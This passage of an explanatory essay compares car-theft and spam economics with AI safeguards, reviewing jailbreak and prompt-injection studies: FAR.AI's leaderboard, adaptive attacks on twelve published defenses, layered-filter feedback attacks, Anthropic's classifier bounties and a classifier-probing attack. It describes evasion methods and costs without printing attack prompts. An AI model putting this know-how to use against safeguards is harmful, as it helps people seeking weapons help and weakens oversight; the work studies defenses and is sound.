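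The immobiliser therefore seems to have prevented many thefts as well as displacing some. Given the standard error of 0.13, the increase in thefts of unprotected cars could be anywhere from nothing to about two-thirds. The method also looks for displacement only between newer and older cars of the same model, so it may miss a thief who took an old Escort instead of a new Golf. Motorcycle theft had been falling since at least 1995, so van Ours and Vollaard infer that few thieves switched to motorcycles, but they didn't investigate this further. Until the older cars were scrapped, their owners bore some of the thefts that immobilisers diverted from new cars.

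The device reduced thefts most for cheap cars and least for executive cars, which needed protection most. Thefts fell by about half for city cars and other small, inexpensive models, and by 27 to 29 percent for mid-range ones. The estimated drop for executive cars is 15 percent, which is too small to distinguish from no effect. Thieves had been stealing new executive cars about four times as often as new city cars.

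Police investigators reported a similar pattern, although van Ours and Vollaard call these accounts anecdotal. The investigators said the immobiliser deterred people who wanted a joyride or a way home after a night out. Professionals who stole cars to sell could still take the key from a house or a jacket in a restaurant, or haul the car away on a truck. The study left out sports cars and the largest luxury cars, which have high theft rates, so it may understate how much theft by professionals continued.

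Even so, the device was worth its price. It cost about 50 euros per car, and manufacturers had to fit it to 34 cars to prevent one theft, so each prevented theft cost about 1,700 euros. The working paper's estimates of the social cost of a vehicle theft range from 5,000 to 12,000 euros. Each car theft does roughly as much harm as another, as does each spam message, so stopping mostly amateurs can still prevent much of the harm.

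### Why nobody attacks many weakly protected users

Unprotected cars attracted extra thieves, but many people with weak passwords have never lost an account. Florêncio and Herley tried to explain why in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011). They argued that someone who attacks the whole internet at once faces a "sum-of-effort" defense, because he has to spend resources on attempts against everyone, including people who will yield nothing. Security advice often assumes a "weakest-link" defense instead, in which an attacker finds a user's weakest point and breaks in there.

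They give the example of a bank customer whose account can be opened with their dog's name. Suppose, for illustration, that finding a dog's name costs 50 cents and that one account in 10,000 can be opened this way. A million names would cost $500,000 and open 100 accounts, so the attacker would need to steal an average of more than $5,000 from each to make a profit. Some victims would be profitable, but he can't tell which ones until he has paid for all the names.

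Herley (2016) concludes in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that criminals who attack ordinary internet users need either methods that stay cheap at large scale or an efficient way to find suitable victims. Car theft shows how much finding suitable victims matters. A Dutch number plate shows roughly how old a car is, so a thief can pick out an unprotected one from the pavement. Van Ours and Vollaard found that the last cars built without immobilisers had fewer thefts than older unprotected ones, possibly because they looked much like the new models, so thieves left them alone.

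A long period without a break-in is therefore poor evidence that a defense is strong. The customer in the example is safe while criminals have to search a million people for a handful of victims. A jealous former partner who wants this one account may already know the dog's name and, if not, would need only 50 cents' worth of effort to guess it. Cheaper guesses would also weaken this protection, since at half a cent per name the criminals would break even at $50 per account.

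### Publicly known jailbreaks against four AI models

For AI safeguards, the closest equivalent to the Google study is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests by the research organisation FAR.AI. In June and July 2026, FAR.AI tried publicly known kinds of jailbreak on the leading models of four companies, using requests for help with five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks.

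The testers assembled 67 components, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online communities. A computer chose 1,000 combinations of them at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. The combinations were fixed in advance, so this was a static attack. To save money, the testers first ran each combination on eight requests per subject and kept it for that subject if at least half succeeded. They ran those that passed on 24 further requests, with the same pass mark, and then on the full set of 72. A combination that succeeded on at least 75 percent of the full set in any one subject counted as a universal jailbreak.

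They also sent all 360 requests without any jailbreak, ten times each, to see what would happen if someone simply kept asking.

| Model | Plain requests answered at least once (of 360) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
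| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | none found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none found |

Simple persistence had almost no success with three of the models and limited success with Grok 4.5. The differences were much larger when the testers used known jailbreaks. On Grok 4.5, about one in 16 random combinations was universal, compared with three in four of the expert's. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the proportions were one in 56 and almost one in two. The expert used mostly the same components and didn't tailor the combinations to any particular model, so the improvement came largely from knowing which components tend to work.

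The counts are probably too low. An automated system judged the responses, and it made mistakes in both directions when Timm and colleagues compared its judgments with people's on 600 attempts. It missed 23.6 percent of the successful jailbreaks and counted 2.3 percent of the failures as successes. Neither the system nor the people checked whether the answers were accurate, so a successful jailbreak here means detailed, relevant help that might contain mistakes.

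Some results suggest that an additional filter helps. All four companies rejected at least 80 percent of the plain biological requests before the model began to answer, presumably with a safeguard classifier, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were vulnerable in every other subject, where their companies usually rejected far fewer requests at this stage. But GPT-5.6 Sol rejected few of the plain chemical requests this way, and the testers found no universal jailbreak for chemistry on it either, so other defenses must also matter, such as training the model to refuse or checking its answers. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on several layers of defense.

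### What the dollar figures measure

The $58 and $278 are averages. Timm and colleagues divided what they spent on the random search against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. An attacker may need only one, so they also modelled how much he would spend before finding it:

cost ≈ price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried.

The imagined attacker tests each combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than half succeed. He tests the rest on 103 requests, enough to tell with reasonable confidence whether a jailbreak works 85 percent of the time or only 75. If 5 percent of combinations pass the first test, he makes about 13 attempts per combination on average instead of 103. The model's estimate of the effort required is also higher when the successful combinations are minor variations on one idea, since the attacker then has fewer separate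 ways in.

In the four subjects where the search succeeded, the modelled cost is $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Skipping the quick first test would raise the cost of finding a chemical jailbreak for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, from $307 to about $3,300. All these figures assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software. Timm and colleagues say that for anyone else they are more useful for comparing models than as actual prices.

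The formula divides by the number of successes, so it gives an infinite cost when a search finds nothing. In that case, Timm and colleagues use 3 in place of zero, because a search that would find three universal jailbreaks on average still has about a 5 percent chance of finding none (e^(−3) ≈ 0.05). This gives a lower bound of $14,200, which they describe as the least an attacker would have to spend, with 95 percent confidence, if a universal jailbreak exists at all.

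The bound depends heavily on how much testing they did. It is the same $14,200 for all twelve combinations of model and subject in which they found no jailbreak, so it can't show which of those safeguards is strongest. If they had tested ten times as many combinations and still found none, the bound would have been about ten times higher for the same safeguards. The bound also applies only to someone who searches the same way, because another method might find a jailbreak for less.

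Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that repeatedly query the live model and use its responses to improve the next attempt, because running them across so many combinations would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore good evidence about casual adversaries who use attacks already in circulation, but they don't show that either model would resist a determined adversary.

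### Moving to a weaker model

Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists and other malicious users who fail with one model could "shop around" for another that will help them. They didn't measure whether anyone does this. Still, moving to another chatbot is usually easier than switching from one kind of car theft to another, since it may take only a new account. The public leaderboard also shows which models are easier to jailbreak, although FAR.AI withheld details of the successful jailbreaks and shared them with the companies before publication.

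For an attacker who needs only one capable model, the AI market is much closer to Florêncio and Herley's weakest link than to their sum of effort. Grok 4.5 had a universal jailbreak for explosives at a modelled cost of $164. If Grok 4.5 can give the attacker the help he wants, Claude Fable 5's bound of $14,200 adds nothing to his costs. The stronger safeguard would matter more if Claude Fable 5 could do something that models with weaker safeguards couldn't, because switching to one of them would then mean accepting worse help.

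Van Ours and Vollaard suspected that the immobiliser worked as well as it did partly because it was compulsory. Every new car had one, so thieves who wanted a recent model soon ran out of unprotected cars. Van Ours and Vollaard expected this to happen more slowly in countries that left the choice to manufacturers and owners. FAR.AI proposes a minimum standard that every leading model should meet, but companies can decide whether to follow it. Newer models won't necessarily be safer either. The expert-guided combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four subjects there were about as many as before or more.

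## Why does querying the system favour a determined attacker?

FAR.AI's testers chose all 1,500 of their combinations in advance, so the attack was over once a model had resisted the last one. A determined adversary with query access can keep going. More attempts give him more chances to get lucky, and he may learn from the replies how to improve the next attempt. This feedback can save him far more work than repetition does.

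### Repetition

As in Ebel and Mitra's model, if each try has the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For a defense that stops 99 percent of tries, *p* is 1 percent, and the formula gives these results:

| Number of tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

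A defense that stops 99 percent of the people who try once stops fewer than 1 percent of those who try 500 times. An attacker has an even chance of getting through within 69 tries. If the defender makes each try ten times less likely to work, the attacker needs 693 tries for the same chance, which may be little extra work if a program sends them.

More tries help an attacker only if each one is a separate chance to succeed. Turning the same wrong key 500 times won't open a lock. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, points out that mass attacks on computers today often repeat themselves in this way. Every copy of a worm uses the same technique, so a defense that stops one copy usually stops them all. Lohn worries that AI could produce equally large numbers of attacks that differ from one another.

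An average success rate of 1 percent can also hide large differences between requests. Suppose one harmful request in ten works 10 percent of the time and the other nine never work. The average is still 1 percent, but someone who picks a request at random and tries it 500 times has only a 10 percent chance of success, compared with 99 percent if every request worked 1 percent of the time. The two situations look the same in a test that tries each request only once.

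### Feedback

A combination lock with four wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9, has 10,000 combinations. An attacker who tries them in order needs about 5,000 tries on average and 10,000 at most. If each wheel clicks when it reaches the right number, the attacker can solve the wheels one at a time. The tries for each wheel then add up instead of multiplying, so the attacker needs at most ten per wheel, or 40 in total, and 22 on average.

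The difference comes from how much he learns from a failure. Information theorists measure this in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Picking out one combination from 10,000 takes about 13.3 bits. If the lock only opens or stays shut, the first try gives him about 0.0015 bits on average, because the lock will almost certainly stay shut. If he can hear a wheel click at the right digit, the first try on that wheel gives him about 0.47 bits on average, some 300 times as much.

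Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, apply the same reasoning to language models. In their analysis, the number of queries an attacker needs is inversely proportional to the information in each reply, so doubling that information halves the number of queries. A chatbot that displays its reasoning, or the probabilities behind its choice of words, reveals more than one that displays only its answer. Their experiments on seven models fitted this pattern when the attacker adjusted each query to the previous replies. Attackers who ignored the replies needed far more queries, and extra information in the replies helped them little.

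### When layers multiply and when they only add

Developers often put several safeguards in a row, and how much each one adds depends on what the attacker can learn. Suppose three filters each stop 99 percent of attempts, and getting past one makes it no easier to get past the others. A blind attempt then has a one in a million chance (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01) of getting through all three.

Now suppose the attacker can see which filter blocked him and keep whatever got him past the earlier ones. Each filter blocks him 99 times on average before he finds a way past it, so he gets through all three after about 297 failures.

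| Number of filters | Average attempts, blind | Average attempts, learning and keeping progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 199 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 298 |
| 4 | 100,000,000 | 397 |

A fourth filter adds 99 million attempts for the blind attacker and 99 for the attacker who learns. If *k* filters each fail with probability *p*, Lohn gives the chance that at least one of *n* blind attempts succeeds as 1 − (1 − *p*^*k*)^*n*, which is the repetition formula with *p*^*k* in place of *p*. He expects an attacker who learns to fail *k*(1 − *p*)/*p* times. He also considers an extreme case in which a single failure teaches the attacker exactly how to beat a defense, and allows two attempts per defense, so three filters would last for only six attempts.

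Even poor filters can be valuable in combination because their failure rates multiply. In one of Lohn's examples, ten defenses that each fail 43 percent of the time reduce the chance that any of five independent attacks succeeds to about one in a thousand. By the same formula, 27 such defenses would do as well against five million attacks. This works only if the filters fail independently and the attacker has to get past all of them at once. Real cases can also fall between the two columns of the table. A change that gets an input past the second filter may make the first one block it again, so an attacker who knows which filter stopped him may still lose his progress.

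If the filters share weaknesses, their miss rates can't simply be multiplied, even for a blind attacker. Suppose each of the three filters misses 1 percent of attempts, but a tenth of what it misses also gets past the other two, perhaps because the developers trained them all on the same examples. One attempt in a thousand then succeeds, instead of one in a million. A fourth filter with the same weakness would hardly help. In image recognition, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, note that a combination of defenses is usually not much stronger than the strongest one in it.

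Lohn also considers many attackers learning at the same time, with the defender having some chance of catching each one. In his example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defenses, each of which takes about 20 attempts to break. Each failed attempt carries a 5 percent chance of detection. The defender removes any attacker who is detected and repairs what that attacker broke. Lohn calculates that the chance of even one attacker getting through is less than 5 percent.

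That figure seems much too low. His formula assumes that every attacker needs the average number of attempts, but some of the 100,000 will need far fewer. At each defense, an attacker has a 5 percent chance per attempt of breaking it and almost the same chance of being detected, so he gets past it undetected about 51 percent of the time. He gets past all 15 about once in 22,000 campaigns. On average, four or five of the 100,000 attackers would therefore get through, and the chance of at least one break-in is about 99 percent. Lohn's broader claim, that a modest number of extra defenses can offset a huge number of attackers, still holds. With 30 defenses, the chance of a break-in falls to about 0.02 percent. The possibility of detection means that the chances of passing each layer multiply again, because an attacker has to get past every one undetected.

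FAR.AI and the UK government's AI Security Institute tested layered safeguards of this kind on a system they built themselves. Conventional attacks got no answers to a set of requests about catastrophic weapons, but an attack designed to beat the layers one at a time succeeded on 71 percent of the requests when the attackers could tell which layer had blocked each attempt. The researchers advise developers to give every refusal the same format and response time, so that users can't tell which layer produced it. They also advise keeping filter models separate from publicly available ones, because an attacker could practise on a public model without the developer knowing. They recommend testing layered systems with attacks designed for several layers, because ordinary attacks can make such a system look stronger than it is.

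### Hiding a signal and removing a flaw

Giving every refusal the same format takes away the feedback an attacker uses, but it doesn't improve any of the filters. Researchers who tried to protect image classifiers, the programs that recognise what is in a picture, learned how little protection this kind of secrecy can offer. They were defending against *adversarial examples*, images altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the classifier mislabel them.

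Attackers usually find these images by following the classifier's *gradient*, which measures how each small change to the image would affect the result. Goodfellow and Papernot explain why hiding the gradient fails in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* If a classifier reports "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat", an attacker can tell whether his last change brought the image closer to "cat". If it reports only "airplane", small changes seem to have no effect, and he doesn't know which change to make next. But the classifier still mistakes the same images for cats. An attacker can find such images using his own model and then try them on the target, where they often work too.

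Many researchers nevertheless published defenses that worked mainly by hiding the gradient, some without realising it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. Each was said, without a mathematical proof, to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier. Seven relied on hidden or unusable gradients. Athalye and colleagues found ways to estimate the gradients, and broke six of the seven defenses completely and the other partly. The designers of one defense had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues found a practical way to account for the defense's randomness, which cut the classifier's accuracy from 32.8 percent to zero.

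The remaining two defenses trained the classifier on adversarial examples until it labelled more of them correctly, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove their designers' claims. The training removed some of the errors instead of making them harder to find, though the better of the two defenses still got only 47 percent of the attacked images right.

It is hard to tell from a test which of these a defense has done. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes one warning sign, which is that attackers who can't use the gradient succeed where those who can use it fail. More information should never make an attacker worse off, so this result suggests the gradient is misleading him. Athalye and colleagues listed five such signs, and other researchers began to treat the list as a test that a sound defense would pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation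 Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that the list doesn't cover every case, so a defense can pass even though its results come from hiding the gradient.

Athalye and colleagues add that if an attack takes one second on one defense and ten seconds on another, the second defense is no more robust. This is fair when the attacker has his own copy of the classifier, but less convincing when he has to send every query to someone else's server, where extra queries may cost him money or give him away. Hiding which filter blocked him could then be well worth doing. In the example with three filters, it raises his average number of attempts from 298 to a million, provided he can't get the same information from response times or from a similar system of his own.

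### What "eventually" assumes

Security writers often say that a determined attacker will eventually get in. The repetition formula implies this only if the defense still contains a flaw, each try has some chance of reaching it, the attacker has enough tries, and the defense stays the same throughout. A typical chatbot safeguard may meet all four conditions, but each condition fails for some defenses.

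In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that seems to settle whether a flaw always remains. The proof's author, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, said that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts" (NIST, 2026). Vassilev (2025) sets out the proof in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, adapting Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth.

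Vassilev considers statements of the form "every program that prints the prompt *x* is longer than *n*", where *x* is a forbidden prompt. Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement must be true for some of them. If a guardrail could verify a proof of the statement for one such prompt, someone could write a program that searches through forbidden prompts and possible proofs until it finds a valid proof, then prints the prompt it concerns. This program needs only some fixed instructions and the number *n*, which takes about log₂ *n* bits. For large *n*, the program is far shorter than *n*, but it prints a prompt that was proved to require a program longer than *n*, which is a contradiction. The guardrail therefore can't verify any such proof, even though the statement is true for some prompts.

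It is hard to get from this result to a jailbreak. The guardrail can't verify how long a program must be to print the prompt, but it doesn't need to know that to block the prompt. The search in the proof even includes prompts that the policy already blocks. A filter that refuses every message is also a simple counterexample to the broad claim, since it is a finite guardrail that no prompt can get past. A proof about useful guardrails would have to account for the need to answer legitimate requests, which Vassilev's does not seem to do.

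Vassilev's conclusion may still be right for the guardrails that companies use, but it doesn't give an attacker's chance of success or the resources an attack requires. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026) reports the result as a limit on how secure guardrails can be, and adds that it gives attackers no method. Finding the "right prompt" might take ten tries, or more tries than anyone could make. Vassilev says that updating the rules makes attacks harder, because prompts that worked against the old rules may not work against the new ones. In NIST's announcement, he describes the goal as a state in which "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". A defense that achieved this would be resistant in practice, even if it still had flaws.

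There are firmer proofs of a related limit for programs that AI systems write. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who reads each program and decides whether it may run. One program checks even numbers in turn, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. No such number exists if Goldbach's conjecture is true, but mathematicians have neither proved nor disproved the conjecture, so nobody can currently certify that the program is safe. Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper who demands checkable evidence can approve every safe program without also approving some unsafe ones. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar result, that no automatic guardrail can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones.

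Neither proof rules out a gatekeeper who also refuses some safe programs. He can turn away the Goldbach program because he can't tell what it will do. Pérez-Acle suggests approving programs from a checkable list that includes everything the gatekeeper must allow, nothing he must refuse, and no doubtful cases. He also stresses that his theorems describe the worst case and give no probability of harm. In his simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the hard cases were rare, so they are mainly a problem when someone constructs them on purpose.

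### Defenses that persistence alone does not defeat

A defender can remove a flaw by limiting what any input can cause. If a program can read a user's email but can't send anything, it can't forward the email to a stranger, whatever instructions an attacker hides in it. Goodfellow and Papernot give the example of *differential privacy*, a method of training a model so that nobody can learn from it more than a set amount about any one person's data. The guarantee holds regardless of the attacker's knowledge or skill. It applies to the finished model, so further queries don't weaken it.

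Sometimes a way in exists but the attacker has no realistic chance of finding it. A cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. Every guess has some chance of being right, so by the repetition formula an attacker who keeps guessing will eventually succeed. But a computer that had tried a trillion keys a second since the beginning of the universe would have had about one chance in 800 million of finding the right one. A sound cipher also doesn't reveal when a guess is close, since a key with 127 correct bits is as useless as a random one. If a programming mistake let the attacker test one bit at a time, he would need at most 128 tests. Goodfellow and Papernot say the defender seems to have the advantage in cryptography, as long as assumptions such as correct implementation hold.

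A chatbot can't use this kind of protection to decide which questions to answer. A cipher's owner has a key that the attacker lacks, but a chatbot must give useful answers to strangers who can write anything they like. A harmful request may differ from a legitimate one only in its purpose. Cryptographers can count the possible keys, but developers can't count the inputs that would get past a chatbot's safeguards, so nobody can calculate an attacker's chance of success in advance.

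Limiting the number of attempts works even when there are few possibilities to try. A bank card's PIN has only 10,000 possibilities, the same as the lock, but a thief who gets three guesses has a 0.03 percent chance of finding it. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* that machine-learning researchers have been too quick to assume that attackers can make unlimited queries. Login systems lock an account after repeated failures, and Eykholt and colleagues see no reason why an AI system shouldn't also respond to suspicious behaviour.

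They tested this with two kinds of attack on an image classifier. Without monitoring, all of the attacks succeeded, after an average of 7 to 72 queries. Then they added simple detectors that compared each query with the previous 50 and raised an alarm if two were too similar. The attackers then succeeded undetected in 6 to 49% of trials, depending on the attack, the detector and the classifier's training. Attackers who hid their probes among harmless queries did better, and Eykholt and colleagues report almost complete success with enough harmless queries between probes. But this takes many more queries, and the attacker has to guess how many past queries the detector checks.

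A cap on tries also has to apply to the attacker, not just to each account. At *p* = 1 percent, five tries give him about a 5 percent chance of success per account. If he can open 100 accounts, he again has 500 tries and a 99.3 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Changing the defense can make what an attacker has learned useless. If the clicking lock's combination changed at random after every try, his chance of opening it in 40 tries would fall from 100 percent to 0.4 percent. Repeated repairs can also reduce his chance of ever succeeding. Suppose his first try has a 1 percent chance of success and the defender halves the chance after each failure, to 0.5 percent, 0.25 percent and so on. These chances add up to 2 percent, so even if he tries forever, his chance of getting in is less than 2 percent.

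Few defenders could keep halving the chance like that. Suppose instead that the chance falls from 1 percent on the first try to 1/2 of a percent on the second, 1/3 of a percent on the third and 1/4 of a percent on the fourth, and so on. The sum of these chances has no upper limit, so an attacker who never stops is certain to succeed eventually. But he would need nearly 10³⁰ tries for even odds, compared with 69 if the chance had stayed at 1 percent.

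## What happened when AI defenses met attackers who adapted?

Designers of AI defenses often test them with static attacks, or with an attack program not adjusted to the defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defenses, choosing for each an attack they expected to defeat it. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses.

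### Twelve defenses and the attacks fitted to them

Nasr and colleagues tested ten defenses against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. Some add protective instructions to the model's prompt, and some retrain the model on examples of attacks. Others use a safeguard classifier or depend on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

In most of the attacks, a program proposed an input, observed how the defended model responded, and used the result to improve the next input. The program that attacked most of the prompt-injection defenses could make up to 800 queries per task. Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes and collectively beat all 40 challenges.

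They wanted to know whether each defense works, not how hard it is to break, so they assumed that the attacker has plenty of computing power. In their view, a defense isn't secure if a cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours. This is stricter than the definition of a resistant defense used here, since a day on a cluster may cost more than the attacker would gain. But the program rarely used its full budget. The median number of queries before its first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and the defense.

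Two of the defenses only add text to the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests prompt injection on an AI assistant doing simulated office tasks. AgentDojo's own static attack succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both defenses. Contestants produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching.

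These figures depend heavily on the model behind the defense. Each cell gives the static attack's success rate, then the adaptive search's success rate, and in brackets the median number of queries before the search first succeeded. PIGuard is a safeguard classifier. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 retrained to resist prompt injection.

| Added defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
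|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% (13) | 0% → 75% (58) | 35% → 100% (14) | 5% → 96% (37) |
| Spotlighting | 28% → 99% (14) | 0% → 47% (73.5) | 28% → 99% (14) | 1% → 99% (37) |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% → 95% (14) | 0% → 69% (38) | 25% → 100% (17) | 4% → 99% (37) |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% (46) | 0% → 49% (82) | 1% → 61% (45) | 0% → 64% (93) |

The 1 percent figure is for Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, where the static attack succeeded only 5 percent of the time without Spotlighting. The low figure is therefore mostly due to the retraining. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting reduced the static attack's success rate only from 30 to 28 percent and made almost no difference to the adaptive search.

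The static test was least informative for GPT-5 Mini. Its attacks never succeeded, with or without an added defense. The adaptive search succeeded on 75 percent of the tasks with no added defense, 47 percent with Spotlighting, and 69 percent with Prompt Sandwiching, so "above 95 percent" doesn't hold for every model. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise the figures for GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this.

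PIGuard is the most useful deterrent of the three. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it cut the static attack's success rate from 30 percent to zero and raised the median number of queries the adaptive search needed from 13 to 46. The real delay is longer, because the median leaves out the tasks on which the search failed. The search also received the classifier's confidence score with each reply, which a real attacker usually wouldn't see. However, PIGuard also reduced the share of legitimate tasks Gemini completed from 74 percent to 39 percent.

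The last two columns also show roughly whether two layers multiply the attacker's work or only add to it. The median was 14 queries for plain Llama 3.3, 37 with the retraining, 45 with PIGuard and 93 with both. If the two delays added up, the last figure would be 68, and if they multiplied, about 119. The actual figure is about halfway between, though the medians are an imprecise guide because they leave out the failures.

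Keeping a defense's design secret helped only a little. The MELON defense runs the model a second time, on a different task that the attacker doesn't know about, and looks for suspicious actions that appear in both runs. On Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76 percent of the time with no information about how MELON works and 95 percent with full details.

At least one contestant succeeded on each of the 29 tasks that both people and the program attempted, while the program succeeded on 69 percent. But this compares hundreds of people with a program that ran once per task. The best contestant among those who tried all 29 succeeded on 75 percent. Most submissions failed. Fewer than 1 percent worked against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, but contestants submitted enough to win that challenge too.

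Nasr and colleagues succeeded 100 percent of the time against Circuit Breakers, a defense against jailbreaks, and 71 percent of the time against PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Pro. These scores aren't comparable across defenses, because they attacked each defense separately and used its designers' choice of test where they could. They accept that classifiers can still block unsophisticated attacks, which makes classifiers worth having against casual adversaries.

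Some systems have the AI plan its actions before it reads any untrusted material, so hidden instructions can't change the plan. Nasr and colleagues left these systems out of their tests because the attack was bound to fail on most of the chosen tasks. They caution that the design suits only some kinds of work. Still, the twelve failures are evidence against defenses that try to make a model ignore or recognise bad instructions, not against those that limit what the instructions can do.

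### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Companies can put more work into safeguards for their own products than most researchers can put into a published defense. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two classifiers, one that checks inputs and one that checks outputs. Anthropic wanted to release more capable models without helping people who have a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of rules about what to allow and block. For example, it allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic had a language model write many examples based on these rules and trained the classifiers on those examples.

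To test a prototype, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computation to be practical.

Anthropic then built a version that needed less computation. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts, it reduced the success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent. It still added 23.7 percent to the model's computation, and it raised the share of harmless requests refused by 0.38 percentage points. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, that rise in refusals was small enough to be due to chance.

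In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it, in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000. (Anthropic's 2026 summary credits the universal jailbreak to the earlier bounty, but the 2025 account places it in the demonstration.)

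Nobody could have predicted this outcome from the 4.4 percent figure. If every attempt had an independent 4.4 percent chance of success, an attacker would have even odds of succeeding within 16. But a jailbreak that works on all eight questions is much harder to find than one that works once.

The 3,700 hours are the combined time of all 339 participants, so they aren't the work factor for a single attacker either. The winner may have spent only a small part of that time. The demonstration was also easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and repaired weaknesses.

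Anthropic introduced a second version, Constitutional Classifiers++, in 2026. The first version checked requests and answers separately, and some attacks succeeded because neither looked harmful on its own. The new version checks them together. To save computation, a first stage reuses calculations the model has already made while answering, and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The extra computation fell to about 1 percent, and in a month of real use the system refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests. A safeguard that adds so little computation and refuses so few harmless requests could be worth having even if it stopped only casual adversaries.

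Testers made 198,000 attempts on the new version over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. Anthropic considers the system its most robust so far. The lack of a universal jailbreak is weak evidence for that by itself. If the new version were no better than the old one, and testers found universal jailbreaks at the public demonstration's rate of one in 3,700 hours, they would still have a 63 percent chance (e^(−1,700/3,700)) of finding none in 1,700 hours. A direct comparison is more convincing. When Anthropic replaced the separate classifiers with one that saw both sides of the conversation, human testers' successful attempts fell by more than half.

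A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse. On a test of advanced science questions, some jailbreaks reduced the model's score from 74 percent to as low as 32 percent. In such cases, the defense has made a successful attack less useful as well as less likely. But the loss varied between jailbreaks, and Anthropic expects that attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

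### A few hundred dollars, after months of work

The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (February 2026) reports that an automated attack got past two deployed systems by seeing only whether the classifier blocked each input. The attack took about $330 and 660,000 queries against Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and $210 and 800,000 queries against the input classifier on OpenAI's GPT-5. An attacker can learn a lot from that many replies, even though each one carries at most one bit of information.

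The prices don't include most of the work, which was developing the attack. That took the UK AI Security Institute months, and a researcher at a leading AI company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack even with the institute's help. If three months of a researcher's time cost $30,000, development would cost about 90 times as much as the $330. Anyone who had finished that work could attack again for a few hundred dollars, much as a spammer can reuse stolen machines. For this reason, the institute withheld some details and released no code.

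The institute also ran the attack on accounts exempt from bans. It says repeated blocked inputs would probably have gotten an ordinary account banned. If the classifier blocked half of the 660,000 queries and the company closed each account after 100 blocks, the attacker would need 3,300 accounts, which might well cost more than the queries. The institute recommends monitoring for patterns across many queries, because a better classifier that judges each exchange separately may not be enough.

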